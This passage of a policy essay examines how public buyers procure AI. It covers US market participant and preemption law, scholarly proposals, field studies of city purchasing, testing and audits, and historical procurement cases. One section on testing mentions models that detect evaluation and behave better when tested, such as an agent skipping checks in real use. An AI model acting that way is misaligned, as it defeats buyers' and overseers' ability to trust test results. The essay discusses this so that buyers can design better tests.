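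In the leading case, *Reeves v. Stake* (1980), the Supreme Court allowed South Dakota to serve its own residents first when selling cement from a state-owned plant during a shortage in 1978. Reeves, a concrete company in neighbouring Wyoming, had bought about 95% of its cement from the plant and had to cut production by about three quarters. The Court reasoned, by five votes to four, that a state running a business may choose its customers as a private trader may. Three years later it applied the rule to public spending, letting Boston require that city residents make up at least half the workforce on building projects the city paid for.

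Alaska tried to go further by selling timber from state land on condition that the buyer partly process the logs in Alaska before shipping them out. A company that exported logs to Japan sued. In *South-Central Timber v. Wunnicke* (1984), four justices concluded that Alaska participated in the timber market but not in the processing market, and so could not use its timber contracts to regulate processing. Justice Rehnquist objected that Alaska could have achieved much the same by selling only to companies with processing plants in the state. His objection has merit, and this limit on state contracts is less secure than the rule in *Reeves* because only four justices supported it.

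Alaska was a seller and a state procuring AI is a buyer, but the reasoning carries over fairly easily. California participates in the market for the AI scribe it buys, but not in the developer's sale of a model to a clinic in Texas, so a contract term that governed the Texas sale would resemble Alaska's condition.

Still, this branch of the law is probably not a state's main worry. A safety requirement that treats Californian and other companies alike doesn't discriminate, and 33 of the 50 top AI companies are in California anyway, according to Newsom's order. States also have a good deal of freedom when they regulate directly. In 2023 the Supreme Court rejected the pork industry's challenge to a California law that bans the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all of those pigs live in other states.

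### What changes when Congress has passed a law

A valid federal law overrides state rules that conflict with it. This is called preemption. Congress can displace state rules explicitly, or a court can infer that it has done so because a state rule obstructs Congress's purpose. *Reeves* does not protect a state from preemption, because it concerns only the limits that courts infer when Congress has been silent. Courts have therefore had to decide separately when a purchasing decision counts as a rule that federal law can displace.

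If a firm broke federal labour law three times within five years, Wisconsin refused to buy from it for three years. One such firm was Gould, whose violations had happened in divisions outside Wisconsin that it no longer owned. Wisconsin argued that it was merely choosing whom to do business with. In *Wisconsin Department of Industry v. Gould* (1986) the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, because Congress had already decided how to enforce the labour law and Wisconsin was adding its own punishment. The state could not plausibly claim that it was trying to get better or cheaper goods.

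In the Boston Harbor case of 1993, the Court was again unanimous but this time upheld the state's purchasing condition. A court had ordered a Massachusetts public authority to clean up the harbour, at an estimated cost of $6.1 billion over ten years. Because a strike could have stopped the work, the authority required every contractor to accept an agreement with the building unions that included a ban on strikes. Non-union contractors argued that federal labour law left such matters to employers and workers. The Court held that the authority was acting as any private owner of a large project might. It said Gould's case was different because Wisconsin had punished conduct unrelated to the firm's work for the state.

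In *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000), the Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts law that restricted state purchases from companies doing business with Burma. The state had passed the law to protest Burma's military government. Such a company could usually win a contract only if its offer was more than 10% cheaper than its rivals'. Three months after the law passed, Congress adopted its own sanctions and let the president adjust them. The Court ruled that the state law interfered with the president's control of US policy toward Burma, and that the law was not exempt just because the state was spending its own money.

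A 2007 decision by the federal appeals court that covers California is probably the best guide for a demanding product requirement. The air quality agency for the Los Angeles area had required operators of buses, refuse lorries and other fleets to buy cleaner vehicles. Engine makers sued, because the federal Clean Air Act generally bars states and cities from setting their own emission standards for new vehicles. The court upheld the requirement for state and local government fleets, accepting that a public buyer, like a private one, may care about more than price.

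These rules resemble Helsinki's points for low-emission buses, but they were compulsory and covered public fleets across a whole region. A US state may therefore be able to set the same product requirement for all its public bodies with less legal risk than a European government faces under the AI Act.

### Two requirements for an AI supplier

Suppose a state hospital in California buys an AI scribe and adopts Lyon's limit, under which no more than 10 notes in 1,000 may contain an invented clinical fact. The state is acting as an ordinary customer, and a private hospital would have the same reason to set the limit. Even if Congress later overrode state AI laws, the Boston Harbor decision would probably protect the limit, unless Congress made clear that it also meant to control states' purchases. The same goes for contract terms on logs, incident reports and notice of model changes.

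Suppose California buys language models only from developers that have an outside body test every new model before release, including models the state will never use. This condition is much harder to present as an ordinary purchasing decision. It affects sales in which California takes no part, as Alaska's timber condition did, and it concerns conduct largely unrelated to the contract, as Wisconsin's list did.

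A supplier's lawyers could also cite Governor Newsom's own words as evidence that California was regulating. His order calls public procurement one of the most powerful tools governments have "to shape market behavior". Pillsbury's *California Executive Order N-5-26* also describes the order as a use of purchasing power to influence how companies develop AI.

But the testing requirement could be lawful even if a court called it regulation. States are allowed to regulate, and California's law on the most advanced AI models took effect this year. Wisconsin lost because of a federal labour statute and Massachusetts because of federal sanctions. Without a federal statute on AI testing, a developer would have to argue that the requirement burdens interstate trade too heavily, an argument that the pork case weakened.

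Free speech protections also limit what a state can require of its suppliers. In 2013 the Supreme Court held that the federal government could not require private groups to adopt a policy opposing prostitution in return for money to fight HIV, because the condition governed what they said outside the funded programme. A requirement to test models is mainly about conduct, so it would be much easier to defend than a requirement that suppliers endorse California's views on AI risk.

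The plan to exclude companies that have violated privacy or civil liberties resembles Wisconsin's list. How it would fare in court depends on which law the company broke. Federal labour law leaves states unusually little room to act, whereas Congress has let them keep their own laws against job discrimination, for example. California could also make the exclusion legally safer by tying it to what the state is buying. A firm that misused medical records is a poor choice to handle more of them, whether the buyer is a state or a private hospital.

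### What Washington has said about state purchasing

*Executive Order 14365*, which President Trump signed on 11 December 2025, directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and directed White House advisers to draft a bill that would override many of them. But the order also directed the advisers not to propose overriding otherwise lawful state rules on a state's own procurement and use of AI. A White House framework of 20 March 2026 kept that exception, according to State of AI.

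A president can't override a state's purchase terms just by signing such an order, but the exception does not bind Congress. In June 2026, a bipartisan House proposal would have overridden state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) describes the targets as state laws "related to AI development". On an ordinary reading, that phrase would not cover a limit on errors in medical notes, but it might well cover a requirement that developers test every new model, even if the requirement appeared in a state purchase contract.

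In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft that could matter more. The draft would override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. If a state then refused to buy any model from a developer whose releases the federal government had allowed, the developer could argue, as in *Crosby*, that the state was undermining a federal decision. A hospital that rejected one AI scribe because it failed a test on the hospital's own consultations would face little risk from that argument. Neither proposal appears to have become law by early December.

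California has returned to legislation for its most ambitious demands. Governor Newsom asked for advice on placing independent evaluators inside AI laboratories and requiring a "kill switch" for the most advanced models in the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), signed in September. The recommendations, published in November, include mandatory safety standards, emergency shutdown orders and a power to cap the use of AI to design its own successors, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). In the Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026), Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to start putting such measures into law in January.

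State legislation suits those aims better than purchasing does, but the Senate draft would override it. The draft would probably leave ordinary purchase terms in force.

### How the European rule differs

A public hospital in Lyon would reach much the same answers about the two requirements, because the EU procurement directive requires the conditions of every purchase to be linked to the subject matter of the contract. A losing bidder can challenge a requirement that lacks this link without showing that it conflicts with another law. In the United States, a similar limit comes mostly from the division of power between the federal government and the states. California therefore has more freedom than the hospital to make demands on a developer's whole business, but Congress could remove most of that freedom with one statute.

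American courts also care more than European courts about why the buyer made the demand. The European judges accepted Austria's environmental aim in the electricity case, although it went well beyond supplying its offices with power. If an American state announces such an aim, its opponents can use it to argue that the state is regulating.

US law allows more local preference than EU law. Under the market participant rule, South Dakota could put its own residents first and Boston could reserve jobs for its residents, whereas EU law barred Dundalk, in Ireland, from insisting on an Irish certificate for its pipes. The market participant rule also doesn't require buyers to be able to check what suppliers promise. California would not breach it merely by accepting attestations that nobody verified, but Lyon would break EU law, as Austria did, if it awarded points for them.

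## Can public buyers check that a safety requirement is met?

A public buyer may be unable to check whether a product meets an otherwise lawful safety requirement. In Europe, that can make the requirement unlawful, as happened when Austria gave points for renewable electricity it could not trace. Albert Sanchez-Graells, a law professor at the University of Bristol, thinks governments should stop expecting buyers to police AI. Felix-Anselm van Lier, a research fellow at Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government, thinks a different kind of contract would help buyers do it better. Researchers have begun to interview the officials and vendors involved and read the contracts they sign.

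### Sanchez-Graells's case against the buyer as gatekeeper

A school that buys toys doesn't need the expertise to test the paint, because standards bodies have set limits for it and laboratories have checked the product. In the Open Contracting Partnership's *Procuring AI is a risky activity* (2024), Sanchez-Graells argues that buyers of AI have no such support, and that nobody can expect them to act as "(mini) AI safety institutes". Even good standards would help less than they do with toys, because the risks of an AI system depend on what the buyer does with it, while a laboratory can find out whether a paint is poisonous without knowing which toy it will cover.

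Buyers also have a conflict of interest. A hospital's purchasing department is there to buy what the clinics ask for. If it must also keep unsafe AI out, it has to police both the supplier and its own colleagues, who may well rank higher. Sanchez-Graells (2023) calls this "two-sided" gatekeeping in *Regulating Public and Private Interactions in Public Sector Digitalisation through Procurement*. After the contract is signed, the clinic and the supplier may both prefer to read a safety clause loosely. Sanchez-Graells writes that the purchasing department has by then become a "(toothless) bystander", in a summary of his research on the blog that announced *Responsibly Buying Artificial Intelligence*.

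The buyer also has to turn broad principles into contract terms. Government policies ask for AI that is fair, safe and explainable, but a bidder needs to know what "explainable" requires. The buyer has to decide whether it wants a reason for every output or a general account of how the model works, who should be able to understand it, and in how much detail. Specialists disagree about how to produce such explanations. A buyer that can't settle these questions will probably cite an industry standard or accept the vendor's own method, which leaves a private standards body or the vendor to decide what the principle means. Orla Lynskey, who reviewed the article for Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, uses the term "regulatory tunnelling" for the risk that a buyer trying to set rules for a vendor ends up following the vendor's rules.

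Contract performance clauses give the buyer little protection. Under EU case law, a buyer may not assess during the competition whether bidders comply with these clauses. It can only ask them to promise that they will, and Sanchez-Graells warns that it may then choose "the best liar". If the winner breaks the promise, the buyer can often only claim money.

These arguments are more convincing for some requirements than for others. Lyon makes the decision itself when it limits invented facts to 10 notes in 1,000 and has clinicians mark the test. It might have to leave the decision to someone else if the requirement were fairness or explainability. But the conflict of interest affects even requirements that the hospital can measure, because a hospital in a hurry can raise the limit to 20.

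### An authority with binding requirements

Sanchez-Graells proposes moving this job from buyers to an independent regulator, which he provisionally names the AI in Public Sector Authority. It would approve or reject the standards that public bodies rely on, and write its own where it found none good enough. It would also license public bodies to use AI, after checking that they had clear lines of responsibility and enough resources to control the technology. Its requirements would bind both the public body and the vendor, whatever their contract said. To resist pressure, it would need independence from politicians and industry, and considerable technical skill.

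He found a partial model in SB 5116, a Washington State bill. It would ban some uses of automated decisions by public agencies. Others would need approval from the state's chief information officer, who would first have to invite public comment.

Unlike a tender, a licence applies when a public body starts using AI, so it can also cover products the body gets for free.

The authority that Sanchez-Graells proposes would need the same scarce experts as buyers do and would face the same lobbying. He replies that most objections to it apply to buyers too. He seems right about expertise and lobbying, since one well-staffed body can learn from every case it sees. But delay would be a bigger problem for a single authority, because thousands of buyers work in parallel while its cases would queue. It would probably have to let low-risk tools through with little or no review.

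### Van Lier's case for better contracts

Van Lier's article "Beyond the Transaction" proposes that governments use procurement strategically to align AI with public values and democratic accountability, according to a notice from the Blavatnik School of Government. In an essay in *Government AI adoption*, van Lier explains that laws set requirements before a system goes into use, while monitoring finds problems afterwards. Procurement could connect the two because the buyer deals with the supplier throughout.

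He doesn't think today's contracts do this. The risks of an AI system often appear only when people work with it, so a contract that tries to specify everything beforehand creates "an illusion of accountability". When something unexpected happens, the contract gives officials no way to intervene.

He recommends what he calls a formal-relational contract. It is still binding, but the parties use it to set out how they will make decisions together, what information they will share and which principles they will follow, rather than trying to predict every outcome. For an AI scribe, that might mean a monthly meeting where doctors and the supplier's engineers review the worst notes and agree on what to change.

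Van Lier draws on experience with complex contracts in fields such as defence and homelessness prevention, so the evidence for AI is indirect. He admits that fairness and explainability are hard to specify and verify, and that vendors know more than buyers. A contract that depends on cooperation also gives the clinic and the supplier more of the freedom that worries Sanchez-Graells, because two parties who get on well can agree to overlook a fault. Lyon could reduce that risk by fixing the maximum error rate in the contract and using the meetings to decide how to stay below it. EU law gives Lyon another reason to do this, since a buyer that leaves too much open may later have to hold a new competition.

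A simpler argument for procurement is that buyers can use it now. Kim and Kesari (2026), in *How State Governments Should Purchase AI*, point out that American states can put better terms into their contracts without passing a law. A few large vendors sell to many states, so a term one state negotiates may be easier for the next to get.

### How officials actually buy AI

Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, concluded that most AI reaches the cities they studied without a formal competition, although much of this debate assumes that there is a tender. They interviewed 19 employees of seven American cities between December 2023 and June 2024, and read the cities' purchasing handbooks and contract templates. An employee can buy a subscription with a city payment card if it costs less than a set amount, in some cities without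 having to tell anyone. One city's pilot of a generative AI tool cost $5. A city can also use a free service, accept a donation or join a contract that another government has negotiated.

The donations can be substantial. The software company Palantir gave New Orleans its predictive policing technology as a philanthropic gift. No money changed hands, so the city's usual checks did not apply, and key officials and council members had no idea the partnership existed, according to Tech Policy Press' *Want Accountable AI in Government?*

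Vendors also add AI to software that a city already uses. Employees told Johnson and colleagues that they had struggled to switch off new AI features in office programs they needed. One city was uncomfortable with Zoom's AI notetaker, so it stopped paying for Zoom.

The pattern does not seem limited to American cities. For the Open Contracting Partnership's *The surprising shifts in how the public sector is buying AI* (2025), researchers spoke to more than fifty practitioners and experts in the United States, Europe and elsewhere, who also described free pilots, grants, academic partnerships and features added to existing tools. Neither team counted purchases, so "most" is a judgement based on what people told them. Johnson and colleagues found their cities through professional contacts, and large cities are overrepresented. A hospital that spends £1.9 million on a scribe will normally hold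 some kind of competition, but the safety terms in the tender don't protect patients whose doctors are already using a free transcription app.

When the cities did ask questions, vendors often refused to answer. For example, they withheld accuracy figures for different demographic groups and would not say whether they would train models on city data. Officials also did not always know what to ask or how to judge the answers. In one chatbot purchase, nobody raised the possibility that the chatbot would invent information. A privacy manager said her department asked vendors for a statistical measure of how well their models fitted the data, but could not tell whether the number was good.

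One city's IT director turned down a product after the vendor told her that basic information about its model's performance was "proprietary". She could do this because her city required an AI review before a purchase. In other cities, reviewers lacked that power, and purchases went ahead even though vendors had not met the cities' standards.

The contracts tend to confirm what the officials said. Kim and Kesari classified 3,771 provisions from 215 AI contracts in California, Florida and Utah, and found that 77% were boilerplate, such as clauses on events beyond the parties' control. Transparency provisions, which include audit rights and reporting duties, made up 5.3%, cybersecurity provisions 3.0%, and fairness and accountability provisions 2.4%. These shares are a rough measure, because a single clause giving the buyer the right to test a model can matter more than many others, and the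 shares don't show how many contracts lacked such a clause.

According to Kim and Kesari, the Michigan unemployment agency's contract for a new computer system had no meaningful provision for an independent audit of the system's performance. From 2013 the system wrongly accused tens of thousands of people of benefit fraud, and Kim and Kesari report that 93% of its accusations were false. An auditor could have checked the system without advanced techniques, by drawing a hundred accusations at random and reviewing them by hand.

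The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Local government needs better support for responsible procurement of AI* (2024) analysed 16 pieces of guidance and legislation and concluded that British councils still lacked adequate support. The Local Government Association's *Responsibly buying AI* also reports that staff need help to question AI companies and to write contract clauses that let them track a product's effects.

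On expertise and bargaining power, the field evidence mostly supports Sanchez-Graells. But the IT director needed authority within her own city, not a national regulator, to refuse a bad product. A mayor or a hospital board can grant that authority fairly quickly. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) also gives Van Lier some support. It reports interviews with nine vendors and ten public officials, and one official recalled that a vendor had given honest, imperfect answers because it "felt safe in the relationship". This is a single anecdote about what a vendor disclosed, and it doesn't show whether the vendor's product became safer.

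### Why is AI hard to test on delivery?

Buyers of complicated goods usually run an acceptance test before they accept and pay for the product. The cities in Johnson and colleagues' study often could not do this properly, because vendors required a signed contract before giving access to the system. Several city employees regretted their contract terms only after harm had appeared. A larger buyer can insist on testing earlier, as Lyon does, but the results may still be misleading.

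One reason is that the test may not match real use. Suppose a scribe invents a fact in 0.5% of notes from consultations without an interpreter, but in 4% of notes from consultations with one. If a tenth of the test consultations involve an interpreter, the product scores 0.85% overall and meets Lyon's limit of 1%. If the clinic that uses it needs an interpreter for three patients in ten, the real rate there is 1.55%, which is over the limit even though nobody cheated and the test report is accurate.

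Staff also find new uses for a product. Doctors who like the scribe may start using it for family meetings, where five people talk at once, even though the hospital tested it only on conversations between two people.

Unlike a water pipe, an AI product keeps changing after inspection because the supplier updates it, so a hospital's test covers only the version it tried. Johnson and colleagues found that vendors even added AI to products under existing contracts, so a city could acquire a new AI system without making a new purchase.

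Developers have also reported that some recent models show signs of detecting when they are being evaluated. This is a problem for buyers if a model behaves better when it detects a test, and tests that use actors reading from a script may be easy to detect.

For Lyon's limit on invented facts, the effect is probably small, because a scribe that mishears the name of a medicine will also mishear it in a test. The effect could be larger where the result depends more on what the model tends to do than on its skill. For example, an AI agent that handles referrals might skip a tedious check in everyday use but carry it out when the case looks artificial. The hospital can make its test cases look more like everyday work. It can also score a random sample of real notes, which is the better safeguard but is possible only once the product is in use.

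### Shared testing by a government institute

If thirty hospitals each ran a test like Lyon's on five products, their clinicians would spend about 50,000 hours finding out much the same thing. A public institute could run the test once, keep the test consultations secret, and employ people who know how to design it.

Sharing also helps with the interpreter problem if the institute publishes separate error rates for different kinds of consultation. A hospital that knows the scribe fails in 0.5% of ordinary consultations and 4% of interpreted ones can work out the rate for its own patients. It would still have to check its own conditions, such as the microphones in its consulting rooms, but a much smaller test might be enough.

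The Local Government Association has called for something similar in England, with testbeds for high-risk AI designed for local government. Existing bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute mainly study severe risks from the most advanced models, so they would need different staff to judge clinical notes or benefit decisions. An institute would also have to replace its test material regularly, or suppliers would learn to pass the test without improving the product. It can't test everything, and shared testing makes most sense for a product that hundreds of public bodies want and least for software that one agency has ordered for itself.

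### Outside audits

Audits suit questions that an expert can answer from records, such as whether a supplier deletes data on time or investigates complaints. The city of Everett, Washington, has a broad right to audit the firm Govstream under a contract for an AI feature. Under the terms published by the city, Govstream must provide the information, documents and staff needed for an audit at no extra cost to the city, and keep its records for at least seven years after the final payment. The audit is meant to confirm that Govstream complies with the agreement, so the right is most useful where the agreement sets a figure that an auditor can check.

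An AI model's behavior is harder to audit. Royall (2025), in *Cities Need a New Model for Incentivizing Responsible AI*, points out that AI lacks the independent laboratories and certification that buyers rely on in other sectors, and that audit methods vary. Two auditors could examine the same AI scribe and reach different conclusions without either making a mistake.

Sanchez-Graells has long objected to letting vendors assess themselves. His *Governing the Assessment and Taking of Risks in Digital Procurement Governance* (2022) criticised emerging EU and British AI rules for relying on self-assessment, and considered external checks as an alternative. But he doesn't trust a private audit market to provide them. Buyers who can't tell a safe model from an unsafe one may not be able to tell a good audit from a bad one, and he recalls how much faith regulators put in auditors before the financial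 crisis. The risk of a bad audit is greatest when the supplier chooses and pays the auditor. A hospital can avoid that by choosing the auditor itself and prescribing the test, though it then needs some of the expertise it wanted from the auditor.

### Central purchasing

A central purchasing body can employ specialists that a small town can't afford, and a vendor will find it harder to ignore fifty buyers than one. *Spending wisely* (Machirori and Studman, 2024) recommends a related step for Britain, a national taskforce on the procurement of AI in local government.

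American states already buy most of their AI through shared contracts. In a collection of more than 600 state contracts from the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, over four in five went through one cooperative programme, NASPO ValuePoint. A lead state holds the competition and negotiates the terms, and other states and local governments can then use the contract. If the lead state does not ask for a right to test, all the other buyers may lack one too. Johnson and colleagues found that cities that joined such contracts often did not renegotiate them.

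Central purchasing spreads whatever terms the first contract contains, and it leaves the conflict of interest largely in place. Sanchez-Graells notes that public bodies often remain free to buy elsewhere, and tend to keep some control over the final terms even when they buy centrally. The central body is well placed to write a good testing clause, but it may never see how a clinic uses the product, and somebody in the clinic still has to use the clause.

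### The GovAI Coalition's fact sheets

San José started the GovAI Coalition in 2023 so that American local governments could share AI policies and contract templates. It had more than 150 member agencies in March 2024, according to the Carnegie Endowment, and 900 by June 2026, according to Kim and Kesari. Vendors may not sit on its procurement committee. Its best-known product is the AI FactSheet, a set of 23 open-ended questions for vendors on topics such as training data, performance and bias.

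Kuehnert and colleagues examined 39 completed sheets. Two of the researchers scored the answers from one to three, using a scale published by the Center for Democracy & Technology. Vendors did best at explaining what their product was for, with 16 of the 39 sheets getting full marks. Twenty-two sheets got the lowest mark for their answers on training data. One vendor wrote that it had trained its model on "tens of thousands of images" without saying what the images showed.

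The answers on performance matter most for safety, and 21 sheets contained no results. Of those, 18 named a measure, such as accuracy, but gave no number. Other vendors gave a number without describing the test, for example "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". None had used a public test dataset, so a buyer could not compare two products. Some reported how much time their software saved, which is useful but does not measure errors.

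The interviews help to explain this. The coalition publishes many of the sheets in a searchable list, and vendors treated them partly as advertising and worried that competitors would read them. Some vendors could not have answered anyway, because they had built their product on another company's model and knew little about its training. The coalition mostly checked whether a sheet was complete rather than accurate.

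Kuehnert and colleagues worked closely with the coalition but advised it not to base a quality certificate on the sheets alone. They see the sheet as a way to start a conversation, followed by pilots, audits and tests. This seems right, because an empty answer about performance gives a buyer good reason to ask again, and a second refusal gives good reason to look at another product. A buyer could also improve the form by asking for the number of errors, the number of cases and a description of the test, since an open text box makes it easy for a vendor to write about "high accuracy" instead.

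### The right to test again

Kim and Kesari propose that states make contract renewal depend on performance, under the rule "no test, no renewal". This rule would help most if contracts were shorter. The state contracts in the Electronic Privacy Information Center's collection ran for seven years on average, and a language model may change many times in that period, so a buyer also needs the right to test after each important update. Lyon's draft clause and the US government's GSA clause provide for this in different ways.

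The right is useful only if the test can detect changes, and small changes are hard to detect. Suppose an update doubles the share of notes with an invented fact from 1% to 2%. If Lyon scores 1,000 notes from each version, it has slightly less than an even chance of finding a statistically significant difference. For an 80% chance, it would need to score about 2,300 notes from each version, which would take clinicians more than 1,500 hours. A rise from 1% to 5% is much easier to detect, and about 300 notes from each version would normally be enough.

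A hospital can therefore afford to check each update for serious deterioration, but probably not for modest deterioration. It could detect modest deterioration more cheaply by scoring a few dozen real notes every week and combining the results over several months. Hana, an IT analyst whom Johnson and colleagues interviewed, worked in a city that did something similar with a gunshot detection system. The vendor supplied neither evaluations nor advice on doing them, so she and her colleagues devised their own measures and monitored the system. Other employees in the study thought the vendor should do that work. A contract can make the vendor pay for it, but a vendor has little reason to look hard for its own errors, so the buyer should choose the sample.

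## Do public buyers' requirements change what suppliers sell to everyone else?

If the hospital in Lyon limits invented facts and checks the result, its own patients get better notes. The supplier decides whether patients at a private clinic across the street get them too. Governments have hoped before that public requirements for cars, computer networks, accessible software and green buildings would lead suppliers to offer the same to everyone, but the results have been very mixed.

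### When would a supplier change its product for everyone?

A supplier accepts a new public requirement if its profit on the public sales at stake exceeds the cost of complying. It then sells the changed product to all its customers if that costs less than keeping a separate version for the government. Ben Dor and Coglianese expect a single version to cost large contractors less.

A supplier can meet a public buyer's requirement by changing its product for all customers or by keeping a separate government version. It accepts the requirement if the profit on public sales exceeds the total cost of developing the change, running it for public customers, and taking the cheaper of those two options. It extends the change to everyone if doing so costs less than keeping a separate version. The cost of extending it includes any sales lost because private customers dislike the change. If they like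 it enough to pay more, that cost falls and can become negative.

Suppose a firm sells an AI scribe to 100 public hospitals and 400 private clinics, and earns €20,000 a year from each hospital. The hospitals consider two requirements. One is a screen on which the doctor must approve each note. The other is a second language model that compares every note with the recording, which uses a lot of computing power. The figures below are also invented and cover one year.

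| Cost | Approval screen | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Development (D) | €300,000 | €300,000 |
| Running it for 100 hospitals (G) | €10,000 | €100,000 |
| Running it for 400 clinics (R) | €40,000 | €400,000 |
| Separate government version (S) | €200,000 | €200,000 |
| Total if everyone gets it | €350,000 | €800,000 |
| Total if only hospitals get it | €510,000 | €600,000 |

The firm accepts either requirement because the hospitals bring in €2 million. It gives the screen to every customer but the second model only to the hospitals. If each private clinic would pay €600 more a year for the second model's extra check, the firm would earn another €240,000 a year and would give the clinics the second model too.

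A single hospital would get neither, because the firm would rather lose €20,000 than spend €350,000. Eighteen hospitals would have to ask for the screen before it paid for itself. If the hospitals wanted a €5 million change to the underlying language model, all 100 together would not be enough.

### Government cars from 1964

*Public Law 88-515* (1964) barred the U.S. federal government from buying cars without the passenger safety devices that the General Services Administration (GSA) required. GSA had a year to publish its standards, and carmakers then had a year and ninety days to prepare. The first standards, the Federal Supply Service's *Standard safety devices for automotive vehicles* (1965), took effect on 28 September 1966, about when the 1967 models went on sale.

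Cars sold to the public did get safer in these years, but the dates make it hard to credit GSA alone. In March 1965, before GSA had published anything, *Report From the Editor* (Lewis, 1965) said that Chrysler would fit rear seat belts to all its cars from April, and that Ford and American Motors would follow with their 1966 models. The belts would add $15 to $23 to the price, and customers could decline them. General Motors then made six features standard on its 1966 cars, including rear belts and padded dashboards. Time's *Autos* attributed this to pressure from Congress, and the purchasing law may well have been part of that pressure.

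Almost all 1967 car models had dual brakes and collapsible steering columns as standard, a year before national rules required them, according to *Time*. This is roughly what the model would predict, because a carmaker can leave out a seat belt for any customer who objects, but building two kinds of steering column on one assembly line is expensive. Carmakers also wanted to stay ahead of a general car safety law that Congress passed in 1966. They knew roughly what rules to expect. In July 1966 a newspaper item, *Safety Legislation*, listed 26 provisions that would probably form the basis of the new rules, including both features. Nobody seems to have measured how much of the change was due to government purchasing.

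GSA's influence on the law is easier to see. Congress ordered regulators to issue the first national standards by 31 January 1967 and to base them on existing ones. These included GSA's standards for government cars, which therefore probably shaped the national rules more than the government's small share of car sales would suggest. Time reported that the regulators began with a preliminary list of 23 requirements. The final standards applied to 1968 models.

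Carmakers made little profit on government cars. They sold them at "rock-bottom prices", according to Automotive Fleet's *A Look at the Big Fleet*, because each additional car was very profitable once a factory had built enough of them. They also liked the exposure. But there was a limit to what they would accept. Walberg (1968) reported that GSA's purchasing chief was thinking of switching to compact cars, possibly foreign ones, because prices had risen, too few firms were bidding, and the law let GSA pay no more than $1,500 for a new sedan.

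Once every car had to meet national standards, the government's requirements were no longer higher than everyone else's. In 1970 the National Transportation Safety Board recommended that GSA again set higher standards for the cars it bought, and that the regulator learn from GSA's experience before tightening the rules for everyone. It also wanted GSA to use grades and labels, which the regulator could then consider for all cars. A private buyer could have chosen a car by its grade even if the manufacturer kept selling cars with lower grades.

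### Networking standards that private customers did not want

In the 1980s governments tried to spread Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), a family of standards that would let computers from different makers exchange data. *Standardization in the field of information technology and telecommunications* (Council of the European Communities, 1987), also known as Decision 87/95, committed the member states to making public buyers cite these standards when they bought information technology. Its preamble describes public purchasing as "suitably placed to encourage wider acceptance" of OSI. Buyers could depart from the standards for contracts below 100,000 ECU, for genuinely innovative projects, and where a standard was inadequate or not worth its cost.

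The United States had a similar policy, called GOSIP. From 15 August 1990, federal agencies had to specify OSI when they bought networking products. One aim was to stimulate the development of commercial OSI products, according to *Government Open Systems Interconnection Profile (GOSIP)* (1991) by NIST, the US government's standards institute.

The rival was TCP/IP, the set of rules on which the internet runs. NIST's *TCP/IP or OSI?* (1992) cites a US Commerce Department estimate that the world spent $1.2 billion on TCP/IP products and $550 million on OSI products in 1991, but NIST still expected OSI to win. Two years later, a federal panel concluded that no single family of standards met all the government's needs (NIST, *Availability of Report of the Federal Internetworking Requirements Panel*, 1994). NIST then proposed to end the obligation, in a notice that the NASA engineer Medin forwarded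 to colleagues (*Proposed NIST changes to FIPS 146 and 179*, 1994). The question had long stopped mattering when the EU repealed its decision at the end of 2012.

Digital Equipment, Honeywell and IBM all invested heavily in OSI, according to *The Internet That Wasn't* (Russell, 2013). But their private customers had little reason to want it. A network is only useful if the people you want to reach are on it, and by the early 1990s those people were mostly using TCP/IP. Suppliers could also serve both government and private customers without much trouble. NIST itself advised agencies that already had large TCP/IP networks to buy equipment that handled both OSI and TCP/IP. In the model's terms, R was high and S was low, so OSI stayed in the government version.

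OSI technology often went unused within government too. *GOSIP & compliance* (Purvy, 2022) quotes a history of the period according to which network administrators kept running TCP/IP because the policy covered only what they bought, not what they used. In 1994 Tech Monitor cited unnamed observers as saying that most of the OSI technology bought under the policy had never been unwrapped. The Tech Monitor report is hearsay, but it is consistent with the sales figures.

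OSI also arrived late. The standards committees let every interested party take part, and Russell describes them arguing over whether to write "you will comply" or "you should comply". Agencies moved towards TCP/IP for lack of finished OSI products, according to the website History of Computer Communications. Even an industry group that promoted OSI chose TCP/IP for an internal network in 1987, because its computer supplier did not yet support OSI.

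The US government did more to spread TCP/IP than the rival OSI standards, although it officially backed OSI. Its defence research agency, ARPA, paid researchers to build TCP/IP into popular operating systems. On 1 January 1983 ARPA also stopped supporting the older protocol on its own network, so contractors who wanted to stay connected had to use TCP/IP, not just buy it.

The OSI experience is relevant to some AI requirements. A hospital can require a feature that logs every draft note, and the supplier can deliver it, without anyone ever switching it on. If private customers see no use for the feature either, the supplier has no reason to include it in its ordinary product.

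### An accessibility standard that became law

The European accessibility standard EN 301 549 began as a purchasing tool. In 2005 the European Commission asked the European standards bodies for accessibility requirements that public buyers could put into tenders for computers, software and websites. They published the standard in 2014, with "suitable for public procurement" in its title. It covers, for example, whether a blind person can operate a program with a screen reader and whether a video can show captions.

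Accessibility is a favourable case for the model. Most of the cost is in development. Once a developer has labelled every button for a screen reader, it spends nothing more on labelling when another customer uses the product, so keeping a less accessible version for private customers would save almost nothing. American federal agencies also have to buy accessible technology, and the American and European rules draw on the same international guidelines for web content, so a supplier can do much of the work once for both markets. Large software companies now publish reports on how well their ordinary office products meet EN 301 549.

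It is hard to say how much of this was due to public purchasing, because legislation soon followed. An EU directive of 2016 required public bodies to make their websites and apps accessible, and from 2018 a website built to EN 301 549 was presumed to comply. Since June 2025 the European Accessibility Act has required many consumer products and services, such as smartphones, online shops and banking, to be accessible too. The Commission asked the standards bodies to revise EN 301 549 for that act. A private bank that makes its app accessible today does so mainly because the law requires it, though legislators could use a standard that suppliers already knew from public purchasing.

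### Green city halls in California

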